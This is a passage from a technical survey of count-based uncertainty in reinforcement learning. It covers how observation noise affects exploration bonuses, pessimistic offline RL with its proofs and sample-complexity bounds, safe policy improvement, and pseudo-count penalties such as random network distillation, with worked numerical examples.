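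An agent learns less from a noisy observation than from a clear one. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) proves a version of this for a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options. Each option has a hidden average reward, which may drift over time, and the agent gets only noisy observations of it.

To define the value of exploring an option, Piray lets the agent give up the option for a fixed salary. The salary at which the agent would be indifferent equals its current estimate of the reward plus an exploration bonus, which is the value of the chance to learn more. For a given level of current uncertainty, this bonus never rises as observation noise increases. The proof is that an agent with clear observations can never do worse than one with noisy observations, because it could add the noise itself and copy any strategy the other agent uses. Faster drift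 never lowers the bonus, because there is always something new to learn.

The condition about current uncertainty is essential. Suppose an agent's uncertainty about a fixed average reward has variance 1. One observation reduces this variance by 0.5 if the noise variance is 1, by 0.1 if it is 9 and by 0.01 if it is 99. But after nine observations of each option, the agent knows less about the noisier ones, and a tenth observation reduces the variance by 0.009, 0.026 and 0.008, respectively. At equal counts, moderate noise can therefore leave more to gain from another observation, while extreme noise makes it nearly useless. The theorem rules out noise in itself as a reason to explore, but it does not imply that a count bonus should always be smaller for noisier options. An agent that mistakes noise for real change will explore too much.

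### The same noise under a penalty

Subtracting the bonus from the reward penalizes random observations no matter how much data the agent has. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 safe trips down a corridor with a television and 100 down a quiet one. If each distinct picture has its own count, every picture in the noisy corridor has a count of 1 and a penalty of $\beta$, while the quiet corridor's penalty is $0.1\beta$. The agent avoids the route with a hundred times as much data. A million more trips past the television would not change this, because each trip would add new pictures without raising the counts of the old ones.

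An offline agent never tests its penalty, so it keeps avoiding the harmless corridor. Estimators that share visit counts between pictures reduce the problem but don't remove it. With the linear coin flip network, the penalty after 10,000 trips past a television of 100 random pixels is about the same as after 100 trips down the quiet corridor.

Noise can also hide the danger of an untried treatment. If each patient's record includes a noisy heart trace that never repeats, a table of visit counts gives every treatment for a new patient the same penalty, whether doctors have used it on 10,000 similar patients or on none.

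Even without noise, an agent can know a lot about an input it has rarely seen. Suppose 100 patients received 1 milligram of a drug, 100 received 3 milligrams and none received 2. If the effect is linear in the dose, the estimate at 2 milligrams is the average of the other two, and its typical error is 30% smaller than theirs. A count-based penalty would still be largest at 2 milligrams, because no patient received that dose. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the same point with a linear bandit, where a density-based bonus does not correlate with uncertainty about the best action.

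The remedies for exploration are less safe when uncertainty is used as a penalty. Learning progress falls to zero once a model has finished training on a fixed dataset, so it would leave no penalty. Subtracting estimated noise relies on variance estimates for untried actions, where they are least reliable, and overestimating the variance would cancel a penalty the agent needs. Features that keep only what the agent can influence may leave out a patient's age or allergies, which no treatment changes. A drug that is safe for most patients would then have a high count, and therefore a small penalty, even for a patient who is allergic to it.

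## What can be proved about an agent that avoids rarely tried actions?

Suppose a dataset covers two actions with rewards between 0 and 1. The first was tried once and earned a reward of 1. The second was tried 10,000 times and earned 0.7 on average. A greedy agent picks the first. At 95% confidence, the Hoeffding margin is 1.36 for the first action and 0.014 for the second, so their lower confidence bounds are −0.36 and 0.69. A cautious agent compares these bounds and picks the second.

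More data on the good action would not help the greedy agent. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the best action always pays 0.5, and each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. If ten of the inferior actions occur once each in the data, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them paid 1. The greedy agent then prefers that action, however often the best action occurs. Each average is right in expectation, but choosing the highest one favours averages that are too high by chance. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this spurious correlation, because the agent's choice and the error in its estimate come from the same data.

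Lower bounds remove the problem, and the proof takes one line. Let $r(a)$ be the true mean reward of an action, $\hat r(a)$ its average in the data and $b(a)$ its margin. Suppose every true mean lies within its margin. If $\hat a$ is the action with the highest lower bound and $a$ is any other action, then

$$r(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat r(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; r(a) - 2b(a)$$

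The outer steps use the margins, and the middle one holds because the agent chose the action with the highest lower bound. The agent therefore does at most $2b(a)$ worse than any action $a$ it could have chosen. This limit depends on how often $a$ occurs in the data, not on how many other actions look good. In the example, the agent loses at most 0.027 relative to the second action. The limit relative to the first action is 2.7, which is too large to guarantee anything. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, treat this argument as folklore.

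### A penalty at every step

When actions also lead to new states, the agent has to subtract a penalty from every action value. Rashidinejad and colleagues do this with value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of its successors. Their update resembles that of MBIE-EB with the sign of the bonus reversed:

```
split the N recorded transitions at random into T + 1 equal parts
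V(s) ← 0 for every state s
π(s) ← most frequent action for s in part 0
for t = 1 to T:
    for every state s and action a:
        m ← number of times (s, a) occurs in part t
        r̂, P̂ ← average reward and next-state frequencies
                for (s, a) in part t (r̂ = 0, any P̂ if m = 0)
        b ← sqrt(L / max(m, 1)) / (1 − γ)
        Q(s, a) ← r̂ − b + γ · (average of V under P̂)
    for every state s:
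        if max over a of Q(s, a) > V(s):
            V(s) ← that maximum
            π(s) ← the action that attains it
return π
```

The number of rounds $T$ is $\ln N/(1-\gamma)$. The constant $L$ is $2000\ln(2(T+1)SA/\delta)$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure. An action missing from part $t$ gets a penalty larger than any possible value, so it can't raise $V$ in that round.

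The proof starts from an inequality that must hold for every state, action and round at once. If $P$ stands for the true next-state probabilities, it is

$$\left|\,\hat r + \gamma \hat P V - (r + \gamma P V)\,\right| \;\le\; b$$

where $PV$ is the average of $V$ over next states. The inequality holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, by the same reasoning as the Hoeffding margin. Splitting the data matters here, because $V$ comes from earlier parts and is therefore independent of the transitions in part $t$. Rashidinejad and colleagues say that practitioners can skip the splitting.

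If the inequality holds, the computed value of a state never exceeds the policy's true value there. Subtracting $b$ cancels any overestimate, so $Q(s,a)$ is at most $r + \gamma PV$. The algorithm never lowers $V$, so this bound still holds when later rounds raise the values of the next states. The computed value of a state is therefore always at most the true expected reward of the policy's next action plus the discounted computed value of the next state. Applying this bound to each later state in turn replaces computed values with true expected rewards, and the remaining computed term shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ each time, toward zero.

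The loss follows from comparing the algorithm's values with those of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Each update can underestimate by at most $2b$, so the errors add up along the optimal policy's path:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma} + 2\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[b(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, $\hat\pi$ is the learned policy, and $s_k$ and $a_k$ are the state and action that the optimal policy reaches after $k$ steps. The first term is the error from stopping after $T$ rounds, and it is at most $1/((1-\gamma)N)$. The second term contains only penalties on states and actions that the optimal policy uses, so gaps in the data elsewhere don't matter. The same argument works for any other policy in place of the optimal one.

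### How well the data cover a good policy

The coverage coefficient $C^*$ measures whether the data include what the optimal policy does. Let $d^*(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that the optimal policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be that pair's expected share of the dataset. Then

$$C^* = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

If all the data come from the optimal policy, $C^*$ is 1. If a tenth of them do, $C^*$ is at most 10, whatever the rest contain. If the optimal policy takes an action that the data-collecting policy never takes, $C^*$ is infinite.

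Replacing each count with its expected size gives Rashidinejad and colleagues' guarantee, ignoring constants and logarithms:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

The fifth power has three causes. The penalty is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible value, and adding up penalties over the path contributes another $1/(1-\gamma)$. Moving these two factors inside the square root squares them, which gives the fourth power. The fifth factor comes from splitting the data, which leaves each round with about $(1-\gamma)N/\ln N$ transitions.

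To guarantee a loss of at most $\epsilon$, the agent therefore needs on the order of $SC^*/((1-\gamma)^5\epsilon^2)$ transitions. With the 16 states of the four-by-four grid, $\gamma = 0.9$, $C^* = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 1.6 billion transitions. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a loss below about $\sqrt{S(C^*-1)/((1-\gamma)^3N)}$. The amounts of data implied by the two bounds differ by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

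Jin and colleagues avoid the coverage coefficient. They consider episodes of $H$ steps and allow any penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimation error for every state, action and step $h$. They prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\Gamma_1(s_1,a_1) + \dots + \Gamma_H(s_H,a_H)\right]$$

The guarantee requires no minimum coverage, but the right-hand side is large if the data miss what the optimal policy does.

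They also construct such a penalty for problems where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in $d$ known features. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the feature vector, the penalty is

$$\Gamma_h(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data for step $h$. With a separate feature for each state-action pair, this is $\beta/\sqrt{N+1}$, where $N$ is the pair's count at that step. If $K$ recorded episodes cover the optimal policy well, the loss is at most on the order of $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$. Jin and colleagues prove that this method is the best possible up to factors of $d$ and $H$.

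Nobody can reliably compute $C^*$ from the data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two possible first actions. The data-collecting policy takes one of them in only one episode out of $K$ on average. If this rare action is worse than the other, $C^*$ is close to 1, and if it is better, $C^*$ is $K$. But a dataset of $K$ episodes has about a 37% chance of not containing the rare action, and then nobody can tell from the data which case holds. The algorithms don't need $C^*$ to run, but without it their users cannot tell in advance how much data is enough.

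### What the variance adds to the count

A penalty based only on the count assumes the worst possible variation in outcomes. Li and colleagues use a Bernstein bound, which also takes into account how much the value of the next state varied in the data. Apart from a negligible extra term, and a cap at $1/(1-\gamma)$, their penalty is

$$b(s,a) = \max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{\ell\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}{N(s,a)}},\;\; \frac{2\ell}{(1-\gamma)N(s,a)}\right\}$$

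where $\mathrm{Var}(V)$ is the variance of $V$ over the observed next states and $\ell$ is a constant times a logarithm.

Suppose $\ell = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so values range from 0 to 10. Two actions have 10,000 records each. One always leads to the same state, while the other leads equally often to a state worth 0 and a state worth 10. A penalty based on the count alone, $10\sqrt{\ell/N}$, is 0.32 for both. The Bernstein penalty is 0.02 for the predictable action and 0.16 for the unpredictable one.

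The second term in the maximum is necessary because the observed variance is always zero after a single visit, so a penalty based only on variance would vanish where the agent has the least data. In this example, the second term would be 200, and the cap reduces it to 10, the largest possible value.

With this penalty, and with all the data used in every round, Li and colleagues need only about

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

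transitions, and they prove that no algorithm can do better except by constants and logarithms. Reusing the data saves one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, at the price of a harder proof because the estimates are no longer independent. The Bernstein penalty saves the other. The variances of the individual steps add up to the variance of the whole return, so they cannot all be as large as the count-only penalty assumes.

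In the grid example, the requirement falls from 1.6 billion transitions to 16 million. These figures show how the requirement scales and are not practical estimates, because the explicit constants in Li and colleagues' proof would multiply the 16 million by at least 3 million. Li and colleagues also cap $d^*(s,a)$ at $1/S$ in the coverage coefficient, so if the optimal policy spends half its time in one of 100 states, that state needs only about 1% of the data for a coefficient of 1.

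Li and colleagues tested a finite-horizon version on a gambling problem in which a player bets on coin flips until reaching 50 dollars or going broke. The cautious algorithm beat ordinary value iteration at every dataset size, most clearly when data were scarce, and its loss shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. They set the constant in the penalty to 0.05, whereas their proof requires at least 16, so the theory justifies the form of the penalty much better than its size, as is also true of exploration bonuses.

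### Is caution the best choice?

Xiao and colleagues prove that caution has no advantage in the worst case if the counts are fixed and any action may be the best. They study rules that choose the action with the highest $\hat r(a) + \alpha/\sqrt{N(a)}$. The agent is cautious if $\alpha$ is negative, greedy if it is zero and optimistic if it is positive. For a wide range of $\alpha$ on both sides of zero, the worst-case loss is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. In the worst case, the best action may be the one with the fewest records, and then no rule can reliably identify it.

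This is consistent with the guarantees above because Rashidinejad and colleagues fix $C^*$, which excludes problems where the best action is almost absent from the data. The case for caution therefore depends on believing that whoever collected the data often acted sensibly. If a hospital's records contain 10,000 uses of each of nine useless drugs and one use of an effective drug, an optimistic agent will choose the effective drug and a cautious agent won't.

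Xiao and colleagues also show that no rule is close to the best on every individual problem. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems with two actions each. Rules biased towards different actions do very well on one problem each, but no single rule can do as well on both problems.

There are two arguments for caution. The first is that a cautious agent needs plenty of data on only one good action, while an optimistic agent needs it on all the worse actions. If a random five of ten actions have plenty of data, the cautious rule has the better guarantee in at least 99.6% of cases. With two actions and data on one, the figure is 50%. The second argument is that caution is nearly optimal when each loss is judged relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. But by this standard, missing a good action counts for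 less when there is little data on it, so the second argument doesn't answer the objection that cautious agents miss good actions.

Even with good coverage, a lower confidence bound isn't always the best rule. If there is only one state and the best action makes up two thirds of the data, copying the most common action has an expected loss of at most 0.3% after 100 records, and the loss then shrinks exponentially. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty setting makes the lower confidence bound optimal both in this case and when the best action is rare. Copying can fail when there are several states, because the most common action can be wrong in some of them no matter how much data there is.

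*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar comparison for tasks with a total return of at most 1. Its bound for copying includes a term $(C^*-1)/(2(1-\gamma))$, which does not shrink with more data. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $C^* = 1.1$, this term is 0.5, while the whole bound for a cautious agent with 16 states and 100,000 transitions is about 0.04, ignoring constants and logarithms. If all the data come from an expert, however, no method can have a better worst-case guarantee than copying, except by logarithmic factors.

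### Learning without a penalty

A Bayesian agent averages over the environments consistent with the data, while a cautious agent prepares for a bad one. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) argues for the Bayesian approach using an example with two levers. The dataset covers only the first lever, which gives a reward half the time. A cautious agent with a large enough penalty pulls the first lever forever. The paper's Bayesian agent has a memory and trains on many possible reward rates for the second lever, so it learns to try that lever when deployed and to switch back if it turns out worse.

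Over 100 pulls, the Bayesian agent earned slightly less than the cautious one when the second lever was worse, but much more when it was better. Ten trial pulls of a lever that never pays lose an expected 5 payments, while discovering a lever that pays 90% of the time can gain about 40. This advantage disappears if the agent can't recover from a bad result, either because the first mistake is fatal or because it gets only one decision.

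In larger tasks, removing the penalty brings back overestimated values. Ni and colleagues reduce this overestimation by simulating many steps in a learned model before relying on a value estimate. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256. Their agent often simulates 64 to 512 steps and stops when an ensemble's members disagree too much, so it still needs a measure of uncertainty. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as leading cautious methods and set new records on seven. It did best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, which fits the argument that caution hurts performance most when the data contain few good actions.

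### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement aims to do at least as well as the policy that collected the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) uses a threshold on the count instead of a penalty. If a state-action pair has fewer than $N_\wedge$ records, the new policy takes that action with the same probability as the old one. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with enough records. If doctors give drugs A, B and C to 60%, 30% and 10% of similar patients and only C has too few records, the new policy still gives C to 10% and gives the other 90% whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value.

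Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return falls short of the old one's by at most

$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}} \;-\; \hat\Delta$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $\hat\Delta$ is the improvement that the data appear to show. Unlike the earlier guarantees, this one doesn't require the data to cover an optimal policy. It is extremely loose, though. In their five-by-five grid with four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$ and a maximum return of 1, a threshold of 10 and a $\delta$ of 0.05 make the first term about 181. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million.

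The method worked with much smaller thresholds. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets for each setting and looked at the worst 1% of results as well as the average. Ordinary offline learning improved the average in the grid but often produced terrible policies, because the data contained some actions only once or twice. RaMDP, a method with a count-based penalty, performed very well on average with a penalty constant of 0.003, but failed badly on some small datasets. At 0.002 it behaved as if there were no penalty, and at 0.004 it stayed where data were plentiful instead of going to the goal. The threshold method was safe except for slight failures at low thresholds on the smallest datasets. One variant did even better, although it has no proof of safety. It may use a rarely tried action less often than the old policy, but never more often.

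For continuous states, Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count based on distance. Each record with the same action adds $\max(0, 1-d)$, where $d$ is its distance from the current state, so records at distances of 0.2 and 0.7 give a pseudo-count of 1.1. They tested it on a simulated helicopter with 300 runs per setting. An ordinary deep Q-network did much worse than the old policy. With the threshold, average performance improved when $N_\wedge$ was at least 1, and the average of the worst 10% of runs improved when it was at least 8. RaMDP failed at every setting they tried.

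The method requires the old policy's probabilities, which are missing from some data, such as hospital records. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds for finite problems when the agent estimates these probabilities from the data. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) replaces the hard threshold with limits on how far the policy may change that become stricter as uncertainty grows. The soft version was safer and performed better on average than the original method with a threshold of 10.

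Many errors in the pseudo-count make no difference when the agent uses a threshold, because it only matters whether the pseudo-count is above or below it. But the threshold offers no protection if an untried action's pseudo-count is above it. The independent-feature density model from earlier gave a pseudo-count of 37 to a treatment that nobody had tried on that condition. With a threshold of 10, the agent could give that treatment to every patient with the condition.

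### Where the proof fails for a pseudo-count

The proofs for cautious value iteration require the penalty to be at least as large as the estimation error. An exact count guarantees this because the estimate is an average of $N$ independent outcomes of the same action in the same state. A pseudo-count of 37 doesn't mean that the agent has averaged 37 such outcomes, so the Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds do not apply.

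Suppose a network extrapolates from other patients and estimates the untried treatment's reward at 0.9, when the true mean is 0.2. The standard treatment's average and true mean are both 0.7. Both treatments have a pseudo-count of 37, which gives a margin of 0.22. The lower bound is 0.68 for the untried treatment and 0.48 for the standard one, so the cautious agent picks the untried treatment. It loses 0.5 in expected reward, more than the limit of $2b(a) \approx 0.45$ that the one-line proof would give.

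A pseudo-count that is too low does less damage than one that is too high. If it is a quarter of the real count, the penalty and the limit on the loss both double, but the proof still holds. As in exploration, a larger $\beta$ can make up for pseudo-counts that exceed the real counts by at most a known factor, but not for a large pseudo-count on an untried action. Accurate pseudo-counts for most actions are not enough, because an agent that chooses the action with the highest lower bound will favor any action whose bound is too high.

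Jin and colleagues' proof for their linear penalty covers a generalising count. Apart from the identity matrix in $\Lambda_h$, the expression under the penalty's square root is the inverse count that a linear coin flip network estimates. The identity matrix prevents that network's worst error by giving an entirely new feature of length 1 the full penalty $\beta$ instead of none. But the proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in features known in advance. A deep network learns its features from the data, and they may omit the difference that makes an untried treatment dangerous.

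## How is a count turned into a penalty in offline deep reinforcement learning, and does it work?

The cautious algorithms of the previous section update every action in every state. A deep offline agent trains its value network only on the recorded transitions. For each transition from $s$ to $s'$, it moves its estimate for the recorded action towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

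The maximum covers every action in $s'$, including actions missing from the data. The network has never trained on those actions, so its values for them are extrapolations. The maximum tends to select the ones that are too high. Suppose the data contain 100 records of one action in $s'$ and none of another, and the network values the first at 5 and the second at 9. The target then uses the 9. Later updates carry the error back to earlier states, and because the agent never tries the action, no new data correct the error.

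### Where the penalty has to go

Rezaeifar and colleagues point out that subtracting $\beta/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$ from every reward in the dataset does almost nothing, because every pair it penalises is in the dataset and so has a small penalty. With $\beta = 5$ and 100 records of the action taken in $s$, the target falls by 0.5 and still contains the 9.

Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore penalise the next action:

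$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s',a')}}\right]$$

A count of zero would make the penalty infinite, so the unseen action gets a count of 1. The seen action now scores $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$ and the unseen one $9 - 5 = 4$. The value carried back drops from 9 to 4.5, and it now comes from an action that the data support.

The margin is narrow. If the unseen action's estimated count were 2 instead of 1, its penalty would be 3.5 and it would win with a score of 5.5. A false count of 37, as in the earlier example of an untried treatment, would reduce the penalty to about 0.8 and raise the score to 8.2.

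In a table where the agent updates every pair, the two forms lead to the same policy. Writing $b$ for the penalty, they are

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r - b(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q_k(s',a')\right]$$

$$Q'_{k+1}(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'}\left(Q'_k(s',a') - b(s',a')\right)\right]$$

Substituting $Q' = Q + b$ turns the second form into the first. In the first form, the update for the unseen action subtracts 5 from its value before any other state uses that value. An offline agent never performs this update because it has no record of the action, so only the second form protects the agent.

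The penalty also needs a count for each action in each state, whereas Tang and colleagues could reward exploration with counts of hashed states alone. In this example, a state count would be 100 for both actions in $s'$, so the penalty would lower both values by 0.5 and the agent would still choose the unseen action, with a value of 8.5. Including the action makes counting harder because a robot with six motors adds six continuous dimensions to those of the state.

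### Staying close to the data

Many other offline methods keep the learned policy close to the one that collected the data. Rezaeifar and colleagues connect the two approaches by turning the penalties into a policy that prefers actions with small ones:

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{b(s,a)}{\tau}\right)$$

With the temperature $\tau$ at 1, this policy chooses the seen action 98.9% of the time and the unseen one 1.1%. If an agent loses value in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy and $\pi_b$, its update becomes the penalised update above as $\tau$ goes to zero, provided that every state in the data has some action with no penalty. Counts meet this condition only roughly, because even an action with 100 records has a penalty of 0.5.

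The policy $\pi_b$ can differ a lot from the one that collected the data. If doctors gave one treatment 10,000 times and another 100 times, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.5, and $\pi_b$ chooses the treatments 61% and 39% of the time, whereas a policy that imitated the doctors would choose them 99% and 1% of the time. A count penalty leaves the agent fairly free to choose among well-recorded actions, which helps when the doctors' usual choice is the worse one.

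### Random network distillation as a penalty

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a public collection of fixed datasets for simulated robots and mazes. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert about 100. The locomotion datasets cover three robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. Each dataset's name also describes the policy that collected it, such as "random", "medium" or "expert".

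Rezaeifar and colleagues first tried random network distillation (RND) as the penalty, with the state and action together as input. On a Walker2d dataset, its copying error was about the same for recorded actions as for random actions, shuffled actions and recorded actions with added noise. They switched to a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an action into 12 numbers, given the state, and then reconstructs it. The penalty was the squared reconstruction error, which was mostly higher for altered actions and grew with the noise. This error is not a count, because it can be near zero for any action the network has learned well, whether the data contain that action a hundred times or ten thousand.

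TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, averaged 50.3 with this penalty on 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 52.3 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), which directly lowers the values of actions outside the data. On 12 datasets for a robot hand, TD3 with the penalty averaged 42.6 and CQL averaged 40.3. TD3 with the penalty scored 0.3 or less on six of the hand datasets, so its average there comes almost entirely from the other six.

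Two years later, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the test on Walker2d and got the opposite result. RND separated recorded actions from altered ones about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. The only relevant difference they found in the earlier code was that the trained network had two fewer layers than the frozen network it had to copy. Such a network may copy poorly even on recorded actions, which would make them harder to tell from altered ones. They could not confirm this explanation because the earlier paper did not list its final settings.

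Their RND penalty still scored below CQL. To find out why, they removed the value network and trained the policy only to minimise the penalty. The policy should have ended up close to the recorded actions, where the penalty is lowest. Instead, the penalty stayed far too high, and in some cases the policy moved away from the data.

A policy network for continuous actions improves by following the slope of its objective, so a penalty can rank actions correctly and still be useless if its slope leads nowhere. In a toy problem with four states, Nikulin and colleagues plotted the slope of the RND penalty over all actions. When the frozen network received state and action joined into one vector, the slope was noisy and pointed to the minimum only nearby. They then used feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), in which the state rescales and shifts a hidden layer $h$ that the network computes from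 the action:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; u(s)\odot h + v(s)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $u$ and $v$ are functions of the state. The gradient became smooth and pointed to the right place everywhere.

With this change and soft actor-critic (SAC) as the base algorithm, the resulting method, SAC-RND, averaged 85.2 on 18 locomotion datasets. CQL averaged 73.6, and EDAC, which trains an ensemble of up to 50 value networks, also averaged 85.2. On six AntMaze datasets, in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, SAC-RND scored 76.6 and the best ensemble scored 83.6. On six of the locomotion datasets, SAC-RND's average ranged from 67.3 to 99.9 depending only on how the trained network combined state and action.

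### Adding a count to RND

*Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* extends RND so that it also estimates a count. It freezes several random networks instead of one. Each time a state-action pair comes up in training, the method picks one of the frozen networks at random, and the trained network learns to match its output. After $n$ occurrences, the best prediction $f$ is the average of $n$ random picks. If the frozen networks' outputs for the pair have mean $\mu$ and mean square $B_2$, then

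$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f^2 - \mu^2}{B_2 - \mu^2}\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

The coin flip network is the special case in which the outputs are −1 and +1 with equal probability.

The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one case. Suppose there are two frozen networks with outputs 0 and 2, so that $\mu = 1$ and $B_2 = 2$. After four picks, the correct value is 0.25. However, the average of the picked outputs is 0.5 a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of −0.75, and 1.5 another quarter of the time, which gives 1.25. A negative estimate also has no real square root.

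More data does not fix this. The paper proves that the variance of the estimate goes to zero, but the typical error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, while the quantity it estimates shrinks as $1/n$. In the example, the typical error after 100 picks is 0.2, twenty times the correct value of 0.01. Averaging over 32 outputs and using frozen networks whose mean is closer to zero both reduce the error, but it still grows relative to the correct value as $n$ increases. Coin flips avoid the problem because their mean is exactly zero.

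Even so, the combined bonus followed the true counts better than RND did. In simulated datasets, its divergence from a distribution proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ was 0.048, compared with 0.095 for RND. The final penalty weights the square root of the count estimate by 0.1 and the squared distance between $f$ and $\mu$ by 0.9. During training, the squared distance shrinks to about a hundredth of the square-root term, so the count term ends up larger despite its smaller weight.

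The offline version, SAC-DRND, averaged 86.0 on the 18 locomotion datasets and 76.0 on AntMaze, compared with 82.6 and 60.9 for SAC-RND. Those SAC-RND figures come from a later re-test with ten runs per dataset. Nikulin and colleagues had reported 85.2 and 76.6 from four runs, using an older version of the AntMaze data. Most of the improvement disappears when SAC-DRND is compared with these original figures. ReBRAC, which penalises an action's distance from the recorded one and has no measure of novelty, scored 81.2 and 76.8 in the same comparison.

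The size of the penalty also varied greatly between datasets. On locomotion, the multiplier in the value target ranged from 0.05 to 20. On AntMaze, it was at most 0.01, while the multiplier in the policy's objective was between 0.5 and 5. The penalty there worked almost entirely by steering the policy away from unfamiliar actions. This still protects the value target, because the next action in the target comes from the same policy.

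### Penalising imagined steps

Some offline agents also learn a model of the environment and train on transitions that the model generates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the basic precaution as penalising the policy for visiting states where the model is likely to be wrong, and explains how two methods from that year do this. Subtracting a penalty from the reward works here because the current policy chooses the actions in the generated transitions, so a state-action pair missing from the dataset gets its own update, with a large penalty.

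Kim and Oh (2023), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Count-based Conservatism*, set this penalty with counts. Their method, Count-MORL, gives each state-action pair a hash code in the manner of Tang and colleagues and counts how often the code occurs in the dataset. The theory behind it bounds the error of the learned model, measured by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for a pair with $n$ records is at most

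$$C(s,a) = \min\left(1,\ \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\mathcal M|/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}\right)$$

where $|\mathcal M|$ is the number of candidate models, one of which must be correct. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound says nothing until a pair has 19 records. It is 0.43 after 100 records and 0.043 after 10,000.

Kim and Oh also allow for errors in the count. Let $\hat C$ be the same bound with an estimated count, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest difference between $C$ and $\hat C$ over all pairs. For any policy, the model overstates the expected return by at most

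$$\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\hat C(s,a)\right] + \epsilon\right)$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and the average is over the pairs that the policy visits in the model.

Few analyses of pseudo-counts include such a term, but a single bad collision can make the bound useless. Suppose one unseen pair has an estimated count of 37. Its true $C$ is 1 and its $\hat C$ is 0.71, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.29. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second term alone is then about $26R_{\max}$, even though no two returns in this setting can differ by more than $20R_{\max}$. The bound uses the largest error over all pairs, including those the policy never visits, so the agent may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

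Kim and Oh report that Count-MORL significantly outperformed existing offline methods on D4RL, and that allowing for uncertainty in the counts improved performance further.

Srinivasan and Knottenbelt (2024), in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration*, penalise imagined steps without counting. They train a network to output values near 1 for recorded actions and near 0 for random ones. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this output, so an output of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. They also multiply the outputs along an imagined trajectory to decide when to cut it short; ten outputs of 0.9 give a product of 0.35. The method matched or beat recent baselines on 17 of 24 datasets. The network is meant to output 1 at every cluster of recorded actions, whatever its size, so its output indicates whether the data contain an action but not how often.

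### Counting in a grid

The simplest way to count continuous actions is to divide them into cells. Shen and Huang (2024), in *Grid-Mapping Pseudo-Count Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, split the range of each dimension into equal intervals, number the intervals and combine the numbers into one integer. The agent looks up the count $n$ of that integer and computes the penalty

$$u = \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{n}}$$

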